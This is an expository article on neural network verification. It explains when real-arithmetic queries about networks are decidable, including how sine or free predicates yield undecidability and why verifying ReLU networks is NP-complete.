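# Undecidable and Decidable Real Arithmetic in Neural Network Verification

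## Verification as a question about real-number formulas

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network has a stated property on every input in some range. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes systems and their requirements in logic and uses algorithms to check whether the systems meet them. Verifiers usually treat a network's inputs and outputs as real numbers, so even a narrow range holds infinitely many inputs. Tests can't cover them all, but a single formula about real numbers can. Verification then means determining whether the formula is true, and whether an algorithm can always do that depends on what the formula may contain.

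Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. People can formalize narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image do not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender.

### Networks and formulas

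A feed-forward network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. A layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix A of weights, adds a vector b of biases and applies an activation function f, which gives f(Ax + b). The map from x to Ax + b is called affine. The weights and biases are fixed after training, and Bollig takes them to be rational numbers so that an algorithm can read them exactly. The activation function usually acts on each entry of the vector separately. ReLU, the one that verifiers handle most easily, returns max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and z otherwise. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth functions that involve the exponential function. A classifier has one output per label and assigns the label with the largest output, or the lowest-numbered of these labels if there is a tie.

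Bollig gives an example small enough to read at sight. It has two inputs and three ReLU neurons, and its single output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always sum to x₂, so y is x₂ plus any amount by which x₁ exceeds it, which means the network computes the larger of its two inputs. A second network in the notes has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), its outputs are 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. These are close to the maximum of each pair, but even three million such evaluations would not bound the error on other inputs.

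To make a claim about all inputs one needs quantifiers. A first-order formula over the reals is a statement built from variables that stand for real numbers, arithmetic on those variables, comparisons such as ≤ and =, the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). "If … then" (⇒) is shorthand for a combination of these. "First-order" means that the quantifiers range over numbers only, never over sets or functions. Take

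∃z (x < z ∧ z < y).

Here z is a bound variable, because a quantifier governs it, and x and y are free. The formula is neither true nor false until x and y have values. It is true when x = 0 and y = 1, and false when x = 1 and y = 0. A formula is satisfiable if at least one choice of values for its free variables makes it true, so this one is satisfiable. If a formula also contains a symbol with no fixed meaning, it is satisfiable if some choice of those values and of a meaning for the symbol makes it true.

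A formula without free variables is called a sentence, and it is either true or false. Putting ∀x ∀y in front of the example gives a false sentence, and putting ∃x ∃y in front gives a true one. The ∃ sentence says that the example is satisfiable, so a satisfiability question treats free variables as if "there exists" stood before them.

A class of formulas is decidable if there is an algorithm that takes any formula in the class, halts, and correctly reports whether the formula is satisfiable. The running time can be arbitrarily long. Semi-decidability is weaker, requiring only that the algorithm halt with "yes" on every satisfiable formula, while on an unsatisfiable one it may run forever. Suppose a formula has no quantifiers and consists of strict inequalities (<, >) between expressions in plus, times and sine, joined by "and" and "or". An algorithm can go through all combinations of rational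 values, evaluating the expressions with increasing precision. If the formula is satisfiable, some rational values satisfy every inequality needed to make it true by a positive margin, and the search will eventually find them. If it is unsatisfiable, the search never ends, and someone waiting for an answer cannot tell whether the formula is unsatisfiable or the search needs more time. A second algorithm that halted on exactly the unsatisfiable formulas would make the class decidable, since one could run both side by side, but no such algorithm exists for this class.

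"Decidable" and "undecidable" describe classes of formulas, not single formulas. For example, sin(x) > 2 clearly has no real solution, although it belongs to an undecidable class. Undecidability means that no single method can decide every formula in the class, but a tool may still do well on the formulas people care about.

### From a property to a query

Suppose the maximum network above watches two sensor readings and raises an alarm when y ≥ 1. At the readings (0.5, 0.3) the output is 0.5 and there is no alarm. A natural robustness requirement is that there should be no alarm either when each reading is off by up to 0.2. The permitted inputs form a box, and with N(x₁, x₂) as shorthand for the network's expression the requirement reads

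∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∀y ((0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7 ∧ 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5 ∧ y = N(x₁, x₂)) ⇒ y < 1).

This is a verification condition, a formula that a person or tool generates from a network and a specification. If the formula is true, the network meets the specification.

Solvers usually work on its negation. A "for all" statement fails exactly when there is a counterexample, so negating it turns each ∀ into ∃ and turns "if A then B" into "A and not B":

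∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃y (0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7 ∧ 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5 ∧ y = N(x₁, x₂) ∧ y ≥ 1).

The satisfiability question given to the solver is called the query. Here, it is whether any input in the box sets off the alarm. If the query is unsatisfiable, no such input exists, and the property is proved for all of the infinitely many points in the box. This example can be checked by hand. Since x₂ is positive throughout the box, the output y is the larger of x₁ and x₂. That is at most 0.7, so y ≥ 1 is impossible.

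If the readings can instead be off by up to 0.6, the box contains x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.3, where the output is 1.1, so the query is satisfiable. The solver returns those values, and an engineer can feed them to the network to confirm that the alarm goes off. The property holds exactly when the query is unsatisfiable, which newcomers often get backwards.

A classifier with many labels needs only a longer last clause. If the image at the centre of the box has label 1, the query is whether some x in the box has outputs with y₂ > y₁ or y₃ > y₁, and so on for the remaining labels. Bollig also gives a broader property, in which the starting image is a variable: for every image x in a set R, and every x′ whose total change from x is at most ε, the network gives x and x′ the same label. That formula contains the network twice, once for each image. The total change is a sum of absolute values, which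 a case distinction can express without a new operation. The change in xᵢ is xᵢ′ − xᵢ where xᵢ′ is larger, and xᵢ − xᵢ′ otherwise. If a quantifier-free linear formula describes R, checking the negation again means searching for values that satisfy a quantifier-free condition.

### What the formula may contain

The language of a verification condition specifies which operations it may use, how its quantifiers are arranged, and whether it may contain symbols with no fixed meaning. Changing any one of these can make a decidable class of conditions undecidable.

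The formula for a trained ReLU network needs only linear real arithmetic. The weights are constants, so the formula multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers and never by each other, and ReLU adds only a choice between two cases. In other problems the weights are unknown too. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers faults in the memory that stores a network's parameters and asks whether some corrupted set of weights leads to an unsafe output. Each neuron then multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown activation, so the formula needs polynomial arithmetic even if the network has no nonlinear activation function. Sigmoid and tanh require the exponential function. Sine tends to come from outside the network, for instance from the equations of motion of a pendulum or vehicle that the network steers.

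The property being verified determines which quantifiers the formula needs. Robustness needs only "for all", and its negation needs only "there exists". The claim that a network can produce every possible output needs both: for all y there exists an x with N(x) = y. Its negation also needs both, in the opposite order. Formulas that alternate quantifiers in this way remain decidable in linear and polynomial arithmetic, but are harder to decide. For linear arithmetic, Wurm cites a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag showing that each additional alternation moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes whose first level consists of NP and co-NP.

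A specification may contain symbols without a fixed meaning because it mentions something that nobody has defined. For example, one might write Pedestrian(x) for "image x shows a pedestrian" and require the car to brake whenever Pedestrian(x) holds. If nothing else in the specification constrains the predicate, a counterexample can use any interpretation of it, including one that counts every image as a pedestrian. The property then holds only if the car brakes on every image. Constraining the predicate requires axioms, which normally start with "for all". Linear or polynomial arithmetic with free predicates remains decidable without quantifiers, but once quantifiers are allowed, one free predicate of a single argument makes even linear arithmetic undecidable.

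| What the formulas may contain | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | ∀x ∃y (y > 2x + 1) | Decidable |
| Polynomial arithmetic | ∃x (x·x + b·x + c = 0) | Decidable |
| Polynomials and the exponential | ∃x (eˣ = 3x) | Open; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Polynomials and sine on the whole line | ∃x (x > 3 ∧ sin x = 0) | Undecidable, even with "there exists" as the only quantifier |
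| Linear arithmetic and a free predicate P | P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) ⇒ P(x + 1)) | Undecidable; decidable without quantifiers |

An algorithm that decides a class of formulas also decides every smaller class contained in it. For example, an algorithm for polynomial formulas also handles linear ones, since a linear formula is a polynomial formula in which no variables are multiplied together. It follows that any class containing an undecidable class is itself undecidable. Polynomial arithmetic with sine is undecidable, so it remains undecidable whatever is added to it.

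The exponential row has no answer because nobody knows whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. Alfred Tarski, who proved the polynomial case decidable, raised the question, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still gives a positive answer only as a conjecture. In the 1990s, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds. That conjecture concerns which algebraic relations can exist between numbers and their exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro's *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) reaches the same result through an explicit list of axioms, again assuming the conjecture. Sigmoid and tanh are built from the exponential, so the open question covers a large share of trained networks.

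### Is the theory of the reals undecidable?

The first-order theory of the reals with addition, multiplication and comparison is decidable, however the quantifiers are arranged. The claim that first-order satisfiability over the reals is undecidable, which appears often, is therefore wrong as stated. The theory becomes undecidable with certain additions, for example sine or a predicate with no fixed meaning.

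Part of the confusion comes from a 1936 result by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm decides which formulas of first-order logic are valid (true under every interpretation) or which are satisfiable. But in that setting every symbol is open to interpretation, so "+" may stand for any operation on any collection of objects. Over the reals, "+" means addition and the objects are the real numbers, which leaves much less to vary.

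The theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication is undecidable, but the corresponding theory of the reals is decidable, even though the reals include the whole numbers. A larger domain can make a question easier because it can contain solutions that the smaller one lacks. For example, x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers, which was proved in Leonhard Euler's time, and no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution. In the positive reals, x = y = 1 and z = ∛2 solve the equation.

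For real arithmetic to inherit the undecidability of whole-number arithmetic, a formula would have to define the set of whole numbers, and polynomial formulas cannot. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* explains that every set such a formula defines is a finite union of pieces, each described by polynomial equations and inequalities. On the number line, a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so every such set consists of finitely many points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. Adding sine makes the whole numbers definable, because its zeros are equally spaced along the entire line.

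## How sine or an unknown predicate makes real arithmetic undecidable

To prove a class of formulas undecidable, one usually takes a problem that no algorithm can solve and translates it into formulas of that class. Over the reals, the translation needs a way to pick out the whole numbers, which either sine or a free predicate provides. Poonen (2012) traces every undecidable problem in the survey *Undecidable problems* back to the halting problem.

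### Symbols that may mean anything

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually halts on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly for all programs. If one existed, we could number the programs and write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program x does not halt on input x. H has a number too, so when run on its own number it would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is impossible.

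Church and Turing independently proved that the algorithm David Hilbert had asked for, one that determines whether a first-order formula is true under every interpretation of its symbols, cannot exist. Given a program, one can write a formula with symbols for "step t", "the step after t" and "the contents of memory at step t". The formula states how the program starts, how each step leads to the next, and that no step is a halting step. If the program runs forever, its run is an interpretation that makes the formula true. If it halts at step 50, the rules for the start and for each step imply that step 50 is a halting step, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Hilbert's algorithm could test satisfiability by checking whether the formula's negation is always true, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

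Unsatisfiability is still semi-decidable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1930 that every formula true under all interpretations has a proof, so a program that lists all proofs will eventually refute any unsatisfiable formula, but no comparable search can confirm every satisfiable one.

Real arithmetic lacks that freedom to interpret symbols. An undecidability proof there has to introduce the whole numbers instead, and it usually starts from a problem about equations.

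### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 Hilbert asked for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such algorithm exists, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

Their theorem is that a polynomial equation can describe any listable set of integers. A set is listable if some program, running forever, prints exactly its members. The numbers of the programs that halt form a listable set, because a program can, in each round N, run the first N programs for N steps each and print the numbers of those that have stopped. So there is a polynomial q(a, x₁, …, xₙ) such that q(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has an integer solution exactly when program number a halts. Deciding for which a this equation has an integer solution would solve the halting problem.

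Bayer, David and colleagues (2025), in *Diophantine Equations over ℤ*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that the problem is undecidable even for equations with at most 11 unknowns and degree at most 1.69 · 10⁶³. They note that Zhi-Wei Sun, on whose work they build, has since reduced the number of unknowns to ten. Equations with one unknown are decidable. If the constant term is zero, then zero is a solution. Otherwise, any integer solution must divide the constant term, which leaves finitely many candidates to check. Equations of degree two are decidable with any number of unknowns.

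### Sine picks out the integers

The zeros of sine are the integer multiples of π, and only π itself lies between 3 and 4. So if 3 < p, p < 4 and sin(p) = 0, then p must be π. In that case, sin(p·x) = 0 exactly when p·x is an integer multiple of π, that is, when x is an integer.

Now take any polynomial equation Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 with integer coefficients and write

∃p ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (3 < p ∧ p < 4 ∧ sin(p) = 0 ∧ sin(p·x₁) = 0 ∧ … ∧ sin(p·xₙ) = 0 ∧ Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0).

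The variables range over the reals, but the sine conditions force x₁, …, xₙ to be integers. For example, the only real solution of 2x − 1 = 0 is ½, and sin(π/2) is 1, not 0, so the formula is false. In general, the formula is true exactly when Q has an integer solution. No algorithm can decide all such formulas, because it would also solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

The formula is existential, meaning that all its quantifiers are "there exists" and precede a quantifier-free condition. Ordinary verification queries have the same form. The formula is also fairly small, since ten integer unknowns require only eleven real variables and eleven occurrences of sine.

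Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, give nearly the same proof with 2π in place of π. As printed, their definition of the natural numbers also admits half-integers, because sin(2π · ½) = 0, but fixing the constant at π instead of 2π corrects this. They note that other functions with a repeating pattern also work if an existential formula can use the pattern to define the natural numbers.

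### Richardson's theorem and later sharpenings

Daniel Richardson published the first result of this kind in 1968, two years before Matiyasevich finished the proof about polynomial equations. Richardson used the 1961 theorem of Davis, Putnam and Robinson, which covers equations that also contain powers 2ˣ. Writing 2ˣ as a real function requires eˣ and the constant log 2. *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2025) states the result for functions built from the constants 1, log 2 and π and the functions x, sin x and eˣ by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. No algorithm decides whether such a function has a real root, or whether it takes a positive value anywhere.

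After 1970, Paul Wang built on work by Richardson and Bobby Caviness to prove the result without the exponential or log 2, using only π, x and sine. Laczkovich's *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* (2003) then removed π and most of the nesting, leaving sums and products of integers, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ).

These functions have a single variable, whereas the formula above has many. Poonen explains how one variable can replace n of them. The point

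(x sin x, x sin x³, …, x sin x²ⁿ⁻¹)

moves through n-dimensional space as x varies, and its path comes arbitrarily close to every point. If a continuous function of n variables is below −1 somewhere, it is also below −1 somewhere on that path.

Poonen also sketches a version with inequalities. Using the polynomial q from Hilbert's tenth problem, define

L(x₁, …, xₙ) = −2 + 4·q(a, x₁, …, xₙ)² + G·(sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ),

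where G is a positive polynomial in a and the xᵢ that grows very fast. At an integer solution of q = 0 both added terms vanish and L is −2. Suppose there is no integer solution. Away from the integer points, the factor G makes the sine term large. Close to an integer point, q² is close to a positive whole number, so 4q² alone lifts L above 1. L is therefore either −2 somewhere or greater than 1 everywhere, and no algorithm can tell which for every a.

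Because of the gap between −2 and 1, allowing a small error in the value of L would not help. This version also helps show that formulas made only of strict inequalities are undecidable. Such formulas cannot force p to equal π exactly, but Laczkovich found a variant with sin xᵢ in place of sin πxᵢ.

According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), some contemporaries objected to Richardson's result because it allowed the absolute value. The absolute value is needed only for the further question of whether an expression is zero everywhere. The expression |f| − f is zero everywhere exactly when f is never negative, and no algorithm can decide whether that holds for functions with sine. Neural networks can easily express the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

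### A free predicate can be forced to mean "integer"

No sine is necessary if the formula may contain a free predicate P and "for all". Consider three conditions, where ⇔ stands for "if and only if":

P(0)

∀x (P(x) ⇔ P(x + 1))

∀x ((0 < x ∧ x < 1) ⇒ ¬P(x))

Only one set of real numbers satisfies all three conditions, even though none of them mentions integers and P could in principle be any set of reals.

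1. P holds at 0, so by the second condition it holds at 1, then at 2, and so on upwards.
2. The second condition also works downwards. With x = −1 it says that P(−1) holds if and only if P(0) does, so P holds at −1, then at −2, and so on. P therefore holds at every integer.
3. Let r be a real number that is not an integer, and let n be the integer just below it. Then r − n lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the third condition says that P fails there.
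4. Moving from r − n to r takes a whole number of unit steps, and the second condition says that P has the same truth value before and after each step. So P fails at r. For r = 2.7, P fails at 0.7, hence at 1.7, hence at 2.7.

P is therefore exactly the set of integers. If formulas can also contain products of variables, they can express any statement about integer arithmetic. "For all integers x, …" becomes ∀x (P(x) ⇒ …), and "there is an integer x such that …" becomes ∃x (P(x) ∧ …).

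Satisfiability for this class is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no procedure halts with "yes" on exactly the satisfiable formulas. Let A be the conjunction of the three conditions and the statement that Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has no integer solution. A is satisfiable exactly when the equation has no integer solution. If such a procedure existed, one could run it on A while trying every combination of integers in the equation. Either the search would find a solution or the procedure would confirm that none exists. This would decide Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

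Unsatisfiability is not semi-decidable either. The conjunction of the three conditions with the opposite statement, that Q has an integer solution, is unsatisfiable exactly when Q has no integer solution. A procedure that confirmed every unsatisfiable formula would again decide Hilbert's tenth problem. In Church and Turing's setting, a search through proofs can refute every unsatisfiable formula, but no proof system can do that here.

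### Integers and multiplication together

Neither an integer predicate nor multiplication alone makes real arithmetic undecidable. Linear real arithmetic with a predicate for "integer" is still decidable, for instance using Büchi automata, finite machines that read the infinitely many digits of a real number. Polynomial arithmetic without such a predicate is decidable by Tarski's theorem. With both, a formula can express any polynomial equation over the integers.

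A predicate for "rational number" has the same effect as one for "integer". Julia Robinson proved in 1949 that the first-order theory of the rationals with addition and multiplication is undecidable, using formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists". Whether an algorithm could at least decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions remained open until 2026, when OpenAI proved that none can. *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) shows that 38 unknowns are enough for undecidability, and *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026) defines the integers within the rationals by a polynomial equation with 26 unknowns. Existential polynomial formulas are decidable over the reals but undecidable over the rationals, so restricting the variables of polynomial queries to rational numbers, on the grounds that computers store no others, makes a decidable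 problem undecidable.

The three conditions on P use no multiplication, so they can also be stated in linear arithmetic. There they only add the integers, which leaves the theory decidable. But a free predicate can also represent other sets, so this does not settle whether linear arithmetic with a free predicate is decidable. The predicate's values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on form an infinite string of bits, which a formula can use as a computer's memory.

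*The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (Horbach, Voigt and Weidenbach, 2017) encodes the run of a two-counter machine in a formula. This machine is a program with two whole-number counters that can add one to a counter, subtract one, test for zero and jump to another line. It can simulate any computer. The formula stores each moment of the run in a block of bits. If one block starts at position x, the next starts at 4x. A 1 followed by a 0 at position y = 2x + 3 + c records that the first counter holds c.

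When the machine adds one to that counter, the corresponding mark in the next block belongs at 2·(4x) + 3 + (c + 1). This equals 6x + y + 1, so the rule needs no multiplication except by constants. A final clause requires that the machine never reach its halting line, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine runs forever. The encoding works over the reals as well as the whole numbers, and its only quantifiers are "for all".

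Horbach and colleagues trace the undecidability result for the whole numbers to Hilary Putnam in 1957 and to a 1972 encoding by Peter Downey. Joseph Halpern showed in 1991 that, over the whole numbers, deciding which formulas are true for every choice of P is Π¹₁-complete. This is far harder than the halting problem, and neither the satisfiable formulas nor the unsatisfiable ones are semi-decidable. Halpern's formulas alternate quantifiers twice. Horbach and colleagues need only one alternation, which they use to say that for every position there is a later one where the machine returns to its first line. Their lower bound also holds for linear arithmetic over the reals, but Halpern's matching upper bound covers only the whole numbers, so these results don't establish the exact difficulty over the reals.

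In linear real arithmetic, unsatisfiability is still semi-decidable for formulas whose only quantifier is "for all" and whose only uninterpreted symbols are predicates. A solver can in principle refute every unsatisfiable formula of this kind, but it may run forever on a satisfiable one.

### Why a trained network escapes

A trained network contains nothing like P. Its formula spells out a known function neuron by neuron and leaves a solver no freedom to reinterpret it. (Controllers that run without a time limit can bring undecidability back by another route.)

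A free predicate such as Pedestrian(x) in the specification also leaves the problem decidable, as long as the formula has no quantifiers. If P occurs only in P(s) and P(t), where s and t are linear expressions, one can replace these with Boolean variables b and c and add the condition that b = c if s = t. Any solution of the new formula gives the values of P at s and t, and P can take any values elsewhere. If the new formula has no solution, neither does the original. A formula with more occurrences of P needs one such condition for each pair. The method fails for ∀x (P(x) ⇒ P(x + 1)), which constrains P at infinitely many points.

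Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen gave a more general method in 1979, and solvers that combine several theories build on it. It joins a decision procedure for arithmetic to one for uninterpreted functions and predicates, and the two exchange equalities between the variables they share. Take the query

x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x ∧ P(x) ∧ ¬P(y).

The arithmetic procedure receives only the inequalities and derives x = y. The other procedure receives only P(x), ¬P(y) and that equality, and reports a contradiction. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) states the conditions under which this method decides the combined quantifier-free formulas. Each theory must be decidable, the two may share no symbols except equality, and every satisfiable quantifier-free formula must be satisfiable in an infinite model. Real arithmetic meets the last condition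 because there are infinitely many real numbers.

When a specification places axioms on a free predicate, solvers usually substitute particular expressions for the variables under "for all" and check whether the results lead to a contradiction. Horbach and colleagues note that such methods have worked well in practice but often fail to detect that a formula is unsatisfiable. A verifier that relies on them may therefore fail to prove a true property.

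### Networks with sine activations

Richardson's theorem does not in general imply that no algorithm can verify networks with sine as their activation function.

Hankala and colleagues prove that training is undecidable for networks with sine activations. They define training as the problem of deciding whether a given architecture has weights and biases that bring the total error on a finite data set to a given threshold. The weights are the unknowns. If an edge with weight w carries the input 1 into a sine neuron, the neuron returns sin(w), and a signal that crosses two consecutive edges is multiplied by both weights. The training problem can therefore express products and sines of unknowns, which is all that the proof with p and x requires. With ReLU or identity activations, the same problem is equivalent to deciding existential polynomial formulas, so it is hard but decidable.

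In a trained network, the weights are constants. If the specification is also linear, the query can apply sine to unknowns but cannot multiply two unknowns together, as the undecidability proof does in p·x. The proof therefore does not apply to these queries. Isac and colleagues prove a theorem about fixed networks, but it covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, not sine.

A polynomial specification supplies the missing multiplication. A single layer can receive p, z₁, …, zₙ and return the sine of each. The specification requires that 3 < p < 4, that every output is 0, and that the ratios z₁/p, …, zₙ/p solve Q = 0, with the denominators cleared. These conditions imply that p is π and each ratio is an integer, so a solver for such queries would decide Hilbert's tenth problem. Verifying sine networks with polynomial specifications and unbounded inputs is therefore undecidable,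 even with one layer and every weight equal to 0 or 1.

This proof also fails when the inputs are confined to a bounded box, as they are in most specifications. In a feed-forward network with fixed weights, bounded inputs keep the argument of every sine bounded. Sine has only finitely many zeros on a bounded interval, so it can pick out only finitely many integers. The same is true of a pendulum's equations of motion if the angle stays in a fixed range.

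Blocking one undecidability proof does not provide an algorithm, and the decidability results are narrow. Laczkovich's 2025 paper considers functions of one variable built from x, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ by addition and multiplication. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide whether such a function has a root in a given interval with rational endpoints. This class does not include functions with one sine inside another, which occur in networks with two sine layers.

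## A ReLU network written in linear arithmetic

A trained ReLU network, together with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, translates into an existential formula of linear real arithmetic. The translation is mechanical and keeps the formula short, but every known algorithm for deciding such formulas takes exponential time in the worst case.

### From neurons to a formula

Take one neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₘ, weights a₁, …, aₘ and bias b. Let z stand for the weighted sum before the activation function and y for the neuron's output. The neuron becomes

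z = a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ + b ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z)).

Both sides of the "or" contain only linear conditions. For any inputs, exactly one side is true, and that side determines y. A neuron is inactive when z ≤ 0 and active when z > 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the same pair of variables for each neuron, one connected to the previous layer and one to the next.

For a whole network, one writes this condition for every neuron, with a fresh z and y for each, and uses the y's of one layer as the inputs of the next. The query joins all these conditions and the specification with "and", and quantifies every variable with "there exists".

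Each weight appears once, so the formula is about as long as the description of the network. The fresh variables keep it short. If one instead substituted every neuron's expression into the next layer, then with 100 neurons per layer, the expression for a single neuron in the fifth layer would contain 100 million copies of first-layer expressions.

The negation of "the network maps x to y" can also be written using only "there exists", the quantifier that binds the fresh variables. Negating the formula directly would turn "there exists" into "for all", but this can be avoided because a network has exactly one output for each input. As Bollig observes, the network fails to map x to y exactly when it maps x to some y′ different from y.

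An integer variable t, equal to 0 or 1, can replace the "or". The constraints are then z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − t) and s ≤ M·t, where M is a constant at least as large as |z| can become. The neuron is active when t = 0 and inactive when t = 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that a suitable M is guaranteed only if the specification bounds every input. The version with "or" does not need bounded inputs.

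### The maximum network, solved by hand

The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) computes the larger of its two inputs. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and ask whether the output can be at least 1.1. With h₁, h₂ and h₃ for the neurons' outputs, the query asks for real numbers that satisfy all of these conditions:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ ∧ ((z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (z₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = z₁))

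z₂ = x₂ ∧ ((z₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (z₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = z₂))

z₃ = −x₂ ∧ ((z₃ ≤ 0 ∧ h₃ = 0) ∨ (z₃ > 0 ∧ h₃ = z₃))

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ∧ y ≥ 1.1

Three neurons with two cases each give eight combinations, but the bounds on the inputs determine which case applies for two of the neurons. Since x₂ is never negative, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0, so the output is h₁ + x₂. The first neuron can be in either case because x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, which leaves two linear systems.

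If the first neuron is inactive, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂, which leaves

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂, x₂ ≥ 1.1.

No number is both at most 1 and at least 1.1, so this system has no solution.

If the neuron is active, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which leaves

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ > x₂, x₁ ≥ 1.1.

This system also has no solution, this time because of x₁. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves that the output stays below 1.1 on the whole square. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, the second system has solutions such as x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 0.2, for which the network outputs 0.95.

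Contradictions are rarely this obvious in larger systems, but whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply some of them by positive constants and add them to get a false inequality. In the example, x₂ ≥ 1.1 and −x₂ ≥ −1 add up to 0 ≥ 0.1. Anyone can check such a sum without trusting the solver, but a full proof may need one for every combination of cases, and n undetermined neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers given the plain "or" encoding run into this exponential growth in practice, which is why they built an extension of the simplex method that postpones splitting into cases.

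### Guessing the cases instead of the input

A problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate whose length and checking time are at most polynomial in the size of the instance. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

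In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate for a verification query, since one can run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument. The input is a vector of real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that a satisfiable query always has a solution short enough to write down.

Sälzer and Lange instead guess the case of each neuron, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the cases are fixed, every "or" disappears and the query becomes a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can find a solution to this list, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. The query is satisfiable exactly when some guess gives a solvable list, since the cases that occur at any solution to the query are such a guess.

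Linear programs normally allow only ≤ and ≥, so strict inequalities must be rewritten. For the neurons, one can replace z > 0 by z ≥ 0, because both cases give 0 at z = 0. For a strict condition in the specification, such as y₂ > y₁, one can write y₂ ≥ y₁ + t and maximize t subject to t ≤ 1. The strict condition is satisfiable exactly when the maximum is positive.

The repair also supplies the fact missing from the 2017 argument, that a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a rational solution of polynomial length. Every satisfiable query therefore has a counterexample that one can write down exactly and run through the network. Restricting these queries to rational numbers never changes the answer, although it can for polynomial queries, since x·x = 2 has real solutions but no rational ones.

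The same gap recurs in a later proof about comparing two networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes the gap and closes it by guessing which case each neuron is in.

### 3SAT as a neural network

To show that the queries are as hard as anything in NP, one translates a known NP-complete problem into them. The usual choice is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a formula such as

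(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄).

Each bracket is a clause and contains three variables or negated variables. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". For a clause whose three entries have the values r₁, r₂ and r₃, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃),

where a negated variable enters as 1 − x. If all three entries are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0. If at least one entry is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. The network adds up these results, so with k clauses the sum is k exactly when the assignment makes every clause true. For the formula above, the input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives the sum 3.

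This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network accepts any real number. If every input is ½, each clause has r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 1.5 and counts as true, even when no assignment satisfies the formula. Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot rule this out, because whenever they allow two points they also allow every point in between. The network therefore has to do it, with an extra output for each input x:

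ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½.

This is the distance from x to ½, minus ½, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query requires all these extra outputs to be 0 and the clause sum to be k. The query is satisfiable exactly when the 3SAT formula is, and its size grows only in proportion to the formula's.

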